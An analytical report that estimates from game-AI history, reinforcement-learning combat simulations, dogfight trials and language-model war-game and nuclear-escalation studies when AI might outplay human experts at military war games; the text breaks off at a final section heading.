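*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) describes two attempts. The first agent, built for a master's thesis, began by learning to copy moves from 16,320 games involving strong human players. It then trained through self-play, with extra rewards for holding more land, troops and castles than the enemy. It reached the top 25 on the public ladder in 2025, but beat the best humans only about 10 percent of the time. Its simulator ran about 3,500 turns a second, and the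 rest of the system spent most of its time waiting for games to finish.

For the second attempt, Straka rewrote the simulator to run whole games on a graphics chip. It played about 50 million turns a second, roughly 10,000 times faster than the old one. Straka and colleagues later ran the old simulator on a better computer and measured a gap of 4,900 times. Better code made the simulator 78 times faster on the same processor, and the graphics chip accounted for the rest.

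With that much experience available, the agent no longer needed human games or extra rewards, but it did need an easier start. A beginner moving at random on a full-sized board almost never finds the enemy general, so it has almost no wins to learn from. Training therefore began with the two generals two to six squares apart, and the gap grew in five stages to between 17 and 28 squares.

After seven days and 260 billion steps of training on four chips, the agent beat the top two humans by 199 games to 70. By September 20, 2026, the score was 221 to 85. The agent also came first in ten weekly standings in a row. It won 69.6 percent of 158 games against all human players with ratings of 100 or more, just below the 70 percent in the sample criteria for the fixed-scenario test. That test would also have let the humans practise against a copy of the agent. Straka published the code and other people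 built on it, and by the time of Straka's account the agent had slipped to second on the ladder.

The computing would have cost about $2,000 at rental prices close to those Sokota's team paid. One graduate student and two colleagues had improved their AI from good to superhuman in about a year.

### From the table to an estimate

The simplest estimate uses the gap between the first serious attempt and superhuman play. For the six games that have fallen, the gaps are:

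- Dota 2: 2 years
- Generals.io: 8 years
- Poker: 10 years
- Stratego: 18 years
- Chess: 48 years
- Go: 49 years

The median of these is 14 years. This makes progress look faster than it was, because it leaves out StarCraft II and Diplomacy, which haven't fallen.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their solution is to go through the deaths in order and ask, each time, what share of the patients still under observation survived. Multiplying the shares gives the proportion expected to survive that long. For the games, it gives

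share unbeaten after 18 years = 7/8 × 6/7 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.45

The first two fractions are for Dota 2 and Generals.io. StarCraft II then drops out of the count because only nine years have passed since the first attempt at it, which leaves five games when poker falls. Stratego is one of the last four. The share of games still unbeaten first drops below half at 18 years, which is the new median.

The same calculation gives a median of two years for the gap between playing like a strong human and being clearly superhuman. The gap was one year for poker, Dota 2 and Generals.io, two for Go, three for Stratego and nine for chess, while Diplomacy has gone four years and StarCraft II seven without a clear result. So once an agent can play as well as strong war gamers, superhuman play could follow quickly if somebody keeps working on it. The estimate doesn't cover how long it will take to reach that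 first level.

The 18-year figure is hard to apply to war games because nobody can say which year to count from. In the early 1980s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, built programs to play the superpowers in strategic war games. If we count from then, AI should have become superhuman around 2000. The forecast becomes 2038 if we count from 2020, when Goodman and colleagues set out a programme of research for the British.

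The times for older games also include decades when computers were too slow. Using only the five games whose first attempts came after 2000 reduces the median to ten years. With so few games, choices like this one change the median by nearly a decade.

Selection bias pushes the other way, because researchers pick games they have some hope of winning, with an undisputed score, a fast simulator and plenty of good players to test against. Straka and colleagues say that Generals.io appealed to them partly because it was simple enough to train on a single chip. Games also become famous in AI when a program wins, so a table of famous games will include too few failures. Armed forces choose war games to answer military questions, and a game that suits the question may be very hard to train an AI on.

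Years are also a poor measure of effort. Progress on Stratego came in 2022 because DeepMind had put dozens of people and millions of dollars into it. StarCraft II may have lasted this long mainly because DeepMind stopped working on it in 2019. A forecaster will learn more from finding out whether a capable team has a fast simulator and access to top players than from counting years since the first attempt. Because costs have fallen, many more teams could now try, including small, unknown ones.

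### What makes war games harder

Goodman and colleagues compared war games with the games and simulations that AI researchers use, across 14 features. They found that StarCraft II and Dota 2 resemble war games much more closely than chess and Go do. One of their examples was *Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations*, the commercial game behind Command: Professional Edition. A player may have up to about 1,000 units, more than ten billion possible actions at any moment and around 100,000 decisions to make in a game. StarCraft II is in roughly the same range on all three, so size alone is no longer a good reason to think AI can't play a war game.

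Hidden information is the obstacle that has weakened most since 2020. In Stratego, Ataraxos coped with far more of it than any poker program had. But Stratego players can see where every enemy piece is, while a naval commander may not know whether there is a submarine at all. Generals.io is closer to that problem. Straka and colleagues found a part of their network that seemed to track the enemy's base through the fog. After first contact with the enemy, but before the agent had seen the base, this part focused on the right area or one next to it 79 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a random guess. But each player has exactly one base, so the agent never has to work out how many there are.

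Long games have also become less of a problem. They are difficult because an agent must work out which of its many decisions led to the result. A chess game takes around 40 moves and a Stratego game more than 380, according to Popular Science's *Here’s how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*. The Generals.io agent's practice games lasted about 730 turns on average, and it learned only from who won.

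Moving many units at once remains harder. Stratego and Generals.io allow one move per turn, so neither result helps much here. AlphaStar did command whole armies, but it cost millions of dollars. Goodman and colleagues suggest letting the agent assign each unit a ready-made script, such as "take cover" or "patrol with active sonar". They expect this to speed up learning by orders of magnitude. But an agent limited to scripts can't discover a tactic that nobody has written down, and it may need new tactics to beat the best humans by a wide margin.

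Every self-play result in the table depended on a fast simulator, and Sokota and colleagues limit their hopes for practical uses to problems where someone can build a simulator that is both fast and accurate. Ataraxos learned from 208 billion moves. Suppose a military simulation ran at 10,000 times real time, the speed the US Air Force sought in 2025, and the agent made one decision per simulated minute. One copy would take about 40 years to make that many decisions, while a thousand copies would take two weeks. At 100 times real time, a thousand copies would take four years.

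Money and good engineering can therefore make a simulator faster if the software allows it, but accuracy may be harder to achieve. Straka and colleagues checked their fast simulator of Generals.io by replaying 10,000 recorded games, and it matched the original on every square and every turn. But the rules of Generals.io take a minute to learn. A professional simulation, with its sensors, missiles and weather, would be much harder to copy, and an agent trained on a simplified version may learn tricks that fail in the real software.

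AI has partly solved the problem of changing scenarios. Generals.io creates a new map for each game, so its agent beat the top players on maps it had never seen. But the units, rules and objective were always the same. A war-game scenario may introduce a new missile or a side that only has to hold out for a week to win. Such changes matter much more for the unseen-scenario test than for the fixed-scenario one.

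In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, some strategy does at least as well as its opponent on average, whatever the opponent does, and self-play can aim for it. Games with three or more players offer no such guarantee, because two players can gang up on a third. Even so, Pluribus, a successor to Libratus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, and Cicero did well in seven-player Diplomacy by making deals. Sokota and colleagues also set records in a cooperative card game and in one where two players team up against a third, but only compared with other programs. Two-sided war games avoid the problem, which is one more reason to expect them to fall before those with more sides.

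None of the eight games has a human adjudicator, and Goodman and colleagues also confined their study mainly to games whose outcomes a computer decides. The base rate is therefore relevant to the fixed-scenario and unseen-scenario tests, but gives almost no guidance on when an agent might pass the open-ended one. Cicero comes closest to the open-ended test because it had to persuade people in ordinary language, but its games still ended with an indisputable count of territory.

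## What trained agents have done in military simulations

Trained agents have beaten an expert human in one narrow kind of military simulation, the close-range dogfight between two fighter jets. For larger forces, most published scores compare agents with scripts, which are programs that follow rules written in advance. These scores are weak evidence of how an agent would do against a good officer, who would try something else after repeatedly losing the same way. An agent can learn to exploit a script's predictable behavior without learning to fight well in general, much as the program that beat KataGo at Go still lost to amateurs.

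### Dogfights

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had built agents to fly a simulated F-16 fighter. The agents fought programs written by the organisers and then each other. The best agent, built by a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot was a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons school and flew using a virtual-reality headset.

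If the agent and the pilot had been equally good, the agent would have had about a 3 percent chance of winning all five fights. At the 5 percent error rate used in the sample criteria, five wins out of five imply a true win rate above 55 percent. The agent was probably better than this pilot under these rules, but five fights against one person are far from enough to meet the fixed-scenario test.

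The rules also suited a program. Each side had one aircraft armed only with a gun, and did damage by keeping the other in a narrow cone in front of its nose. The agent always received the exact position and movement of both aircraft, which no real aircraft's sensors can provide, while the pilot had to find the enemy by looking around.

Heron's agent often attacked head-on, which American pilots avoid in training because they might collide. A simulated collision kills nobody, so the agent had no reason to avoid such attacks. Unfamiliar play like this can win a short match by surprise. According to the national security magazine War on the Rocks, when AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it made one move that it estimated a human had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing, and Lee got up and left the room. The F-16 pilot changed tactics for the last fight and survived longer, so with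 more practice the score might have been closer.

DARPA then moved to real aircraft. AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022, and in September 2023 the aircraft fought mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A but did not need to take over. Officials declined to say who won. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let an agent fly a Gripen E fighter in practice combat at long range, where missiles and radar matter most. These flights were evidence that agents can cope with real sensors and flight conditions. They added almost nothing to the public record of wins and losses against people, although agents have probably improved a great deal since 2020.

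### Matches in China

Chinese researchers have staged matches in games closer to those a military staff would play. The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built an agent called CASIA-Prophet 1.0, which reportedly beat human teams 7–1 at a national war-gaming contest in September 2017. If the eight games were independent and the sides evenly matched, the agent would do at least that well about 3.5 percent of the time.

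The score is therefore fairly good evidence that the agent was better than the people it played. It is much weaker evidence that the agent was better than the best players in China, because a contest can attract students as well as experienced officers. A forecaster would also need to know whether the teams swapped sides and whether the agent could see units that were hidden from its opponents.

Chinese state media reported in 2021 that an AI had shot down Fang Guoyu, a prize-winning fighter pilot, in a simulator. The claim is plausible after AlphaDogfight, but a report of one defeat doesn't give a win rate. State media, like the US Air Force's press office, also have an interest in making their country's military AI look impressive. Neither Chinese result should change a forecast of the unseen-scenario test by much.

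### Teaching an agent to command

A dogfight agent controls one aircraft, but a war gamer may control hundreds of units and has to decide each unit's purpose before deciding where to send it. One way to manage this is hierarchical reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial, error and reward, and in the hierarchical version, high-level agents set goals that low-level agents try to carry out. For example, in Lockheed Martin's agent, the runner-up in AlphaDogfight, one network chose a style of flying, such as aggressive or cautious, and a separate network flew each style.

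In *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, Black and Darken (2024) set out to extend the idea to whole forces. Scotty Black, a US Marine lieutenant colonel, was then a doctoral student at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, where Christian Darken teaches computer science. In the long term, they wanted to build a superhuman agent that could advise commanders.

Their design has three levels, which work roughly like this:

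1. A "commander" looks at the whole board and decides which units should work on which task, and whether to attack or defend.
2. A "manager" turns each task into places to go and things to do there.
3. An "operator" moves a single unit.

The lower levels earn rewards for following orders, even if doing so doesn't raise the game's score. An operator ordered to reach a town finds out within a few moves whether it is succeeding, instead of at the end of the game. But it may carry out a bad order perfectly. Black and Darken also acknowledge that the best play within a hierarchy may not be the best play overall. A unit ordered to take one town might never learn to threaten it as a distraction while another unit takes the next.

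Each level also sees the board differently. The simulation, Atlatl, is a turn-based game on a board of hexagons. It records 17 facts about each hexagon, so describing a 20-by-20 board takes 6,800 numbers. The commander sees that board as 25 blocks, each adding up the values for 16 hexagons. It can tell that a block contains four enemy units but not where in the block they are. The operator sees its surroundings in detail, and everything further away is summarized in a ring around the edge of its view, with nearer things weighted more heavily. Because this view is always the same size, an operator trained on a small board can play on a large one.

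### The scores in Atlatl

Black and Darken tested the operator's view first, on a board of 10 by 10 with two to four units a side and one city. Atlatl awards points for destroying enemy units and holding cities, and takes losses into account. Its fighting involves no dice. Two learning agents trained for two million steps on one starting position, and the researchers then scored them and a scripted agent over 1,000 games:

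| Agent | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 814 | 6 |
| Trained, sees the whole board | 1,096 | 63 |
| Trained, sees nearby hexagons in detail | 1,071 | 25 |

The better of the trained agents scored 35 percent more than the scripted one. With this many games, luck can't explain the gap. But the agents had practised on the position they were tested on, so the result doesn't show how they would handle a new one. The scripted agent was also only a baseline. A person can play Atlatl in a web browser, but Black and Darken report no games against people, so nobody can convert 1,096 points into a level of human skill.

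Black and Darken then began training agents on random starting positions, for five million steps. The agent that saw the whole board learned very slowly, while those with the local view learned fairly quickly. Black and Darken had not finished comparing these agents with the scripted one, and warned that the trained agents might prove no better in practice.

Their biggest gain came from letting the agent switch between several ready-made ways of playing, some scripted and some trained. Before each move, a separate network for each way of playing predicts the final score if the agent were to use it for the rest of the game. The agent then uses the one with the highest prediction for that move. The switching agent scored 62.6 percent more than the best single way of playing. Adding more options helped even when they were worse on average, apparently because each was good in a few situations.

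However, each prediction assumes that the enemy will keep following one particular program. A human opponent wouldn't, and the predictions would get worse as soon as the human did something that program never does. The 62.6 percent gain therefore applies to a known opponent and could shrink a lot against an unfamiliar one.

In initial tests for Black's doctoral dissertation, *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), the full three-level hierarchy did not improve performance. Black got better results from a simpler hybrid, in which a trained agent made the high-level decisions and scripts moved the units. This design is close to the one Goodman and colleagues had recommended to the British, and it limits the agent's tactics in the same way.

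Black and Darken concluded that reinforcement learning had not yet reached human level in the long, complex tasks typical of combat simulations, and that no AI agent had been shown to "generally outperform humans" at war gaming. This was a fair summary in 2024, but it predates Ataraxos and the superhuman Generals.io agent. It also partly reflects how rarely anyone had tested an agent against good human players. One doctoral project's disappointing result is weak evidence about what a well-funded team could do now, particularly because Black's agents had so little training.

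### How a slow simulator holds an agent back

The Generals.io agent trained for 260 billion steps, 52,000 times Black and Darken's five million. Straka's simulator could run five million steps in a tenth of a second. An approach that fails after five million steps might work after a billion, but a researcher with a slow simulator may be unable to train for long enough to see it work.

Professional simulations are slow partly because many things in them can affect one another. If each side has 100 units, the software may have to check 10,000 pairs to determine who can detect whom. With 1,000 units a side, there are a million pairs. The software can skip pairs that are obviously too far apart, but the work still tends to grow faster than the number of units.

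A hierarchy solves only part of this problem. A commander that gives orders once per simulated hour makes a sixtieth as many decisions as one that gives them every minute, so it is easier to work out which decision won the battle. But the software still has to simulate the whole hour before the commander learns anything.

Simulation speed also limits how much an agent can search during a match. Suppose an agent has ten minutes to plan the next 24 hours of a campaign. At 10,000 times real time, one copy of the simulation can play out that day 69 times, enough to try seven plans about ten times each, which may be more than a human staff would manage. At 100 times real time, a single run takes over 14 minutes, so the agent can't finish even one before it has to move. It could run many copies at once, or stop each run early and have a neural network estimate who is winning, but the network would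 have to be trained on earlier games, which also takes a lot of simulation.

Training an agent for a professional simulation therefore requires money for computing, and probably access to the software's code. A defence contractor is more likely to have both than a doctoral student.

### From poker to naval warfare

One such company, Strategy Robot, was founded by Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the team behind the poker program Libratus. *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes to Work for the Pentagon* (Simonite, 2019) reports that he started it in early 2018 to adapt his laboratory's technology for government use, including war games. That August, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, awarded the company a $10 million contract to apply its algorithms to military simulations, according to Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense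 Innovation Unit Programme*. The contract was worth more than a thousand times the later cost of training Ataraxos.

Sandholm also received a Pentagon fellowship in 2023, worth $3 million over five years, for work on game theory that could help the military plan against intelligent enemies at every level from tactics to strategy (Carnegie Mellon University, *DOD Selects Sandholm for Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellows*).

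Carnegie Mellon University says the company's products use "computational game theory and opponent exploitation". These two methods lead to different strategies. In a small example, a convoy can take a short northern strait or a long southern one. It scores ten points for arriving safely by the northern strait and six by the southern. An enemy submarine waits in one of the straits, and if the convoy goes that way, the submarine sinks it and the convoy scores zero.

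In game theory, the convoy's best strategy is to choose its route at random, going north 37.5 percent of the time and south 62.5 percent. If the submarine waits in the north, the convoy averages 0.625 × 6 = 3.75 points. If the submarine waits in the south, the convoy averages 0.375 × 10 = 3.75. The submarine's commander can't reduce this average by guessing well or by studying the convoy's past choices.

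Suppose the commander waits in the north 80 percent of the time. The balanced mix still earns the convoy 3.75 points per game. Always going south would earn 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points, about one more per game, but if the commander notices and moves south, every convoy sinks. To beat people by a wide margin, an agent has to exploit their habits, and each time it does so it becomes easier to exploit.

With two straits, anyone can work out the right mix on paper, but *Command: Professional Edition* may offer a player billions of possible actions at once. Strong poker programs kept the problem manageable by treating similar hands as the same, then working out the current hand in more detail as it was played. To do the same in naval warfare, a person or a neural network has to decide which arrangements of ships count as similar. If a program treats two fleets as alike when only one has a submarine in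 the right place, its calculations will ignore an important difference. How Strategy Robot deals with this isn't public.

### The Mindgame Tournament

The US Marine Corps announced in October 2026 that Strategy Robot's agent would play against people in a "Mindgame Tournament", scheduled for December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027. The tournament is the closest thing yet to a public trial of the unseen-scenario test because it uses a professional simulation, *Command: Professional Edition*. According to the maker's description in Marine Corps University's *Road to the Commandant's Cup*, the simulation covers military engagements from just after the Second World War to the near future, mainly at the tactical and operational levels.

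Players log in through the university's online platform. Members of the US armed forces (including reservists), government civilians and defence contractors could apply until November 14. The games involve drone swarms and aircraft carriers with their escorts. Harper says the best performers will win prizes, which the Marines have not specified.

The Marines stress in their message that the agent is "not a scripted computer opponent" and adjusts its strategy during the game. They also call the tournament a step towards bringing "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI of any kind, into war gaming. Their stated purpose is to provide a highly trained adversary for people to fight. A good training opponent doesn't have to be unbeatable, and could be more useful if people can sometimes beat it.

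To help them improve, the human players can discuss a game afterward with a language model that has access to the game's data and can point out strengths and weaknesses. The tournament lasts about four months, longer than the 90 days in the sample robustness clause, so determined players might find a weakness like the one in KataGo and tell each other about it. That would be a real test of the agent if it stays the same throughout. If Strategy Robot repairs the agent between games, as the Libratus team did overnight, players could find several weaknesses and still be losing in March.

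The strength of the human side is hard to predict. None of the four qualifying games in the current Commandant's Cup is *Command: Professional Edition*, so even the best Cup players may be new to the software. Some will also be short of time, because the Cup's third round starts on January 7. But defence contractors may include people who use *Command* for a living, and a few of them would be better opponents than a hundred newcomers. Harper says the participants are "selected" but doesn't say how.

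Harper's report leaves out several other details needed to judge the significance of a win. The most important is whether the agent trained on the tournament's scenarios. If it did, even a crushing victory would count only towards the fixed-scenario test. It also matters whether players swap sides, and whether the agent can see enemy units that its own sensors haven't detected.

It is also unclear how much of the fighting the agent controls. A *Command* player can order a group of aircraft to patrol an area and let the software's built-in routines handle the details. An agent that gives only such orders would resemble Black's hybrid. This would be fair, since people play that way too, but it would test the agent's planning more than its tactics.

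Even the agent's overall record may be hard to find. Prizes for top performers suggest that organisers will rank the human players, and they could publish that ranking without the agent's record. News reports about individual games would be misleading. If 200 people each play one game and the agent wins 90 percent of the games, about 20 people can say they beat it. No results were public in early December 2026.

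## What language models have done in war games

Language models can play a war game without practicing it first, so many researchers have tried them in war games. Very few have tested one against good human players in a game with a winner. The strongest such result is probably still Cicero's at Diplomacy in 2022, although a component separate from the language model did the planning. Later studies have mostly measured other things, such as how closely a model's choices resemble those of experts, how readily it escalates a crisis, or how quickly it can write a plan.

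### Resembling the experts

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with human experts. They recruited 214 players from the military, government, intelligence agencies and universities, and put them in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis in 2026, when an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president wanted to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. In the first move, the teams decided when US forces could open fire and how they could use a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice. It misfired, causing Chinese casualties, and the team had to plan a response.

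The researchers gave the same briefings to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, three models that OpenAI replaced long ago. In each game, a single model simulated a team of six, usually by writing out the team's discussion. The researchers ran 80 games in each set-up, none of them against a human team. They then compared how often the experts and the models chose each of 21 possible actions.

GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. These counts probably overstate how closely the models matched the experts, because 48 teams are too few to reveal small differences. If half of the human teams chose an action, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. On the other actions, the models differed from the experts in consistent ways. In the first move, all three were more likely than the experts to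 tell ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. After the misfire, all three were more likely to call for a surge in domestic defence production.

The study could not show whether these differences were mistakes. Lamparth and colleagues designed the crisis so that no action was best, and a team's choices in the first move did not affect what it faced in the second. They also told the models to simulate human players accurately, so a model that found a better plan than the experts would have failed at its task. GPT-3.5, the least capable of the three models, resembled the experts most.

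An agent that copied the experts perfectly would win about half of its games against them. To do better, an agent has to make some choices they wouldn't, as AlphaGo did against Lee Sedol. But if almost every expert refuses to fire on a boat and a model fires, the model is probably wrong. In the open-ended test, judges may vote against a model because its choices look strange, even if they are good.

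Some of the models' failures were clearer. The simulated team members agreed with one another so readily that the researchers described a "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to their choices. Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation.

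*Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists "role collapse" among the ways that language models fail in open-ended strategic games. This should worry a sponsor who wants to know how a particular adversary might behave. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) argues that even a model that mirrored human decisions wouldn't capture how weird people are. But realism differs from skill, and a model that ignores its character description could still be very hard to beat.

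### Questions and games from a Chinese platform

*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring skill. The researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which also built CASIA-Prophet. They wrote 1,208 questions from games on MiaoSuan, an online war-gaming platform that held records of more than 400,000 games played by people and AI agents. About 150 volunteers, from beginners to national-level players and military strategy instructors, provided the human scores.

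| Task | Best language model | Best human group | Weakest human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the situation | 58.2 (Doubao-v1) | 79.9 (all participants together) | not given |
| Understanding the opponent | 49.1 (DeepSeek R1) | 85.7 | 77.9 |
| Writing a plan | 60.0 (GPT-4.1) | 92.3 | 45.0 |

The low scores for reading the situation may not matter much, because the models had to answer from pictures of the board. An agent connected to the software can receive every unit's position as text.

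The models' poor results on understanding the opponent are harder to excuse, since even the weakest human group beat the best model by almost 29 points. Some questions described a few of a player's moves and asked whether the player liked taking risks. Others gave the player's preferences and asked what the player would do next. DeepSeek R1 scored only 31 on predicting a risk-taker's next move, while every human group scored at least 80, so an agent with that weakness would struggle to exploit a reckless opponent.

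GPT-4.1 scored higher at writing plans than the average participants and much lower than the elite ones. Another language model, Qwen 2.5 VL, graded the plans for accuracy, logic, clarity, predicted consequences and respect for established principles, with a bonus point for innovation. Nobody played the plans out, and a grader like this may score a conventional plan above an odd one that would win. Qwen 2.5 VL also took the test and scored 51.1, behind GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, so it doesn't seem to have favoured its own answers by much.

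Yin and colleagues also built an agent that played complete games. A model from the Chinese company Zhipu chose objectives, and rules written in advance turned them into plans. The agent played against demonstration programs in 16 scenarios, taking each side in turn. Averaged across both sides, its win rate was 5 percent in its worst scenario and 65 percent in its two best. The win rates for a single side are all multiples of 10 percent, which suggests ten games per side in each scenario. If so, the agent won 131 of 320 games, or 41 percent.

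The agent won 63 percent of its games as Red but only 19 percent as Blue, and in six scenarios it never won as Blue. Either the scenarios favour Red or the demonstration program that plays Red is better than the one that plays Blue. Testing the agent only as Red would have made it look fairly strong.

Overall, the agent was a little weaker than the demonstration programs, and Yin and colleagues don't report how those programs perform against people. Some of the weakness may come from the rules that carry out the language model's objectives, since they can carry out a good objective badly. The agent was also preliminary and did no separate analysis of its opponent. Yin and colleagues thought that models could write plans at a professional level within two or three "development cycles". Companies have released several generations of models since then, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to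 what current models can do.

### Nuclear crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) matched three newer models against one another: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two nuclear-armed states in a dispute over territory. Every pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The games used seven scenarios, including a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

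On each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

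Twelve of the games had a deadline and nine did not, although these also ended after 40 turns. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the wins and losses were:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Adding a deadline changed GPT-5.2's play the most. Payne scored each action on a scale where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's highest-scoring action in a typical game rose from 175, which is only nuclear posturing, to 900 when there was a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory after 11 turns and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

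The evidence that deadlines caused this is suggestive but limited. Against Claude, GPT-5.2 lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one. If deadlines made no difference, three wins and three losses would fall this way about one time in 20. GPT-5.2's overall record exaggerates the change, because GPT-5.2 mostly faced Claude without a deadline and the weaker Gemini with one. Payne acknowledges that each deadline was also tied to a particular scenario, so something else about those scenarios may have provoked the escalation.

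Luck also affected the results. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident made its chosen action more extreme. In one of these games, Gemini had predicted a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 chose a "final nuclear warning", which the accident turned into a full strike. Payne counts this among Gemini's failures to predict its opponent, although the prediction was close to what GPT-5.2 had chosen.

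The tournament measured a kind of skill, since the games had winners, but it had no human players, so it doesn't show how the three models compare with experts. At least two of the models were not their makers' strongest at the time. The rules also declared a winner in every game, even one that ended in nuclear holocaust, so a model could lose by refusing to go that far, even though refusing was the better decision.

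Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from its training, in which people rate a model's answers and may reward peaceful ones. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. If it is true, some language models play war games below their real strength because their training makes them less likely to attack, and a developer working for an armed force could probably train much of that restraint away. The scores of a cautious public model may therefore understate what the technology can do.

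In 95 percent of Payne's games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and no model made a concession. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar results when they had AI players handle a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first version, both sides held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again backed away from war, this time without demonstrations. The players started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

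League and Dawson therefore suggest that the game's objectives may cause escalation. Others have blamed the models' training text, which contains much more about deterrence and coercion than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit they can't tell which explanation is right. Their players could also propose any move, while Payne's chose from a list, and this may explain why the results differed.

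For measuring skill, the objective matters more than the escalation. In the first two versions, nobody told Red what to achieve, so there was no way to judge whether it played well. In the third, using nuclear weapons may have been a terrible decision or a reasonable way to pursue a reckless order. A government can judge whether it is safe to take models' advice by counting how often they escalate. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measures legal risk and moral harm, which can serve the same purpose, but neither approach shows whether a model can beat a good general.

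### Making plans faster

The most impressive comparison between AI and military professionals comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, in the summer of 2025, software and people chose the best available weapon to destroy a given target. The software made a recommendation in less than ten seconds and was about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

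In the third experiment, in September 2025, people and AI tools produced whole courses of action, such as ways to move aircraft to new bases or attack a distant target. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the Air Force's own results. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce their options, while the AI tools took under a minute. Of the people's options, 48 percent were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97 percent of the best tool's. The Air Force describes the tools as up to 90 percent faster, but cutting 19 minutes to one saves about 95 percent of the time.

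This comparison probably makes the gap in quality look too wide, because the 97 percent is for the best of seven teams' tools, while the 48 percent is for people in general. Henley doesn't say how many plans the judges assessed or how many of the tools used language models. Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners*, a second-hand account, adds that the organisers deliberately gave people tasks outside their main expertise. If so, specialists would have done better. One officer who took part said some of the AI's plans were about "80% solutions", which made them good starting points.

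People can also make up for a low success rate by writing several plans. If each plan has an independent 48 percent chance of being valid, at least one of three will be valid 86 percent of the time (1 − 0.52³). Writing three takes just under an hour, and the planners still have to recognise a valid one. That is too slow if an enemy launcher will move in ten minutes, but it hardly matters in a game like GE 26, where the players have more than a day to decide on each move.

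The bigger difficulty is that a plan can be valid and still lose. Judges can check that the aircraft have enough fuel, that the missiles can reach their targets and that the plan does what the commander asked for. But whether the plan works depends on what the enemy does. Suppose a planning tool always recommends the shortest safe route to an airfield. Every plan it writes may be valid, but after two raids the enemy will put its air defences along that route. No one was reported to have played the enemy in DASH. The simulation didn't fully include the weather either, so people had to announce closed airfields and delays.

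Choosing well among 300 options for each problem still requires predicting how the enemy will respond. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system that tries to do this by testing each plan in a simulation of movement, weapon ranges and the chance of a hit, with a simulated enemy that reacts as the plan unfolds. This is closer to playing a war game, and a language model that could test hundreds of plans before each move would be using a form of search. But, as with Black and Darken's switching agent, the winning plan might beat only that simulated enemy.

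The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes Frontlines of Rasputitsa, an experiment held in Norway in November 2025 to test language models as players, adjudicators and helpers. In the first phase, AI played a complete game without people. The story held together well, but the AI made "critical procedural failures". When people joined, the AI was good at teaching the rules but worse at applying them accurately. The organisers then rewrote the rules in a more structured format, and the AI followed them much better.

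The centre gives no scores and doesn't name the models, so the experiment can't show how strong they were. It does show that early results may understate what a model can do. A model that keeps breaking the rules will lose, but rule-breaking is easier to fix than poor judgment. In a closed game, the software can reject an illegal move and require another.

### Other strategy games, and newer models

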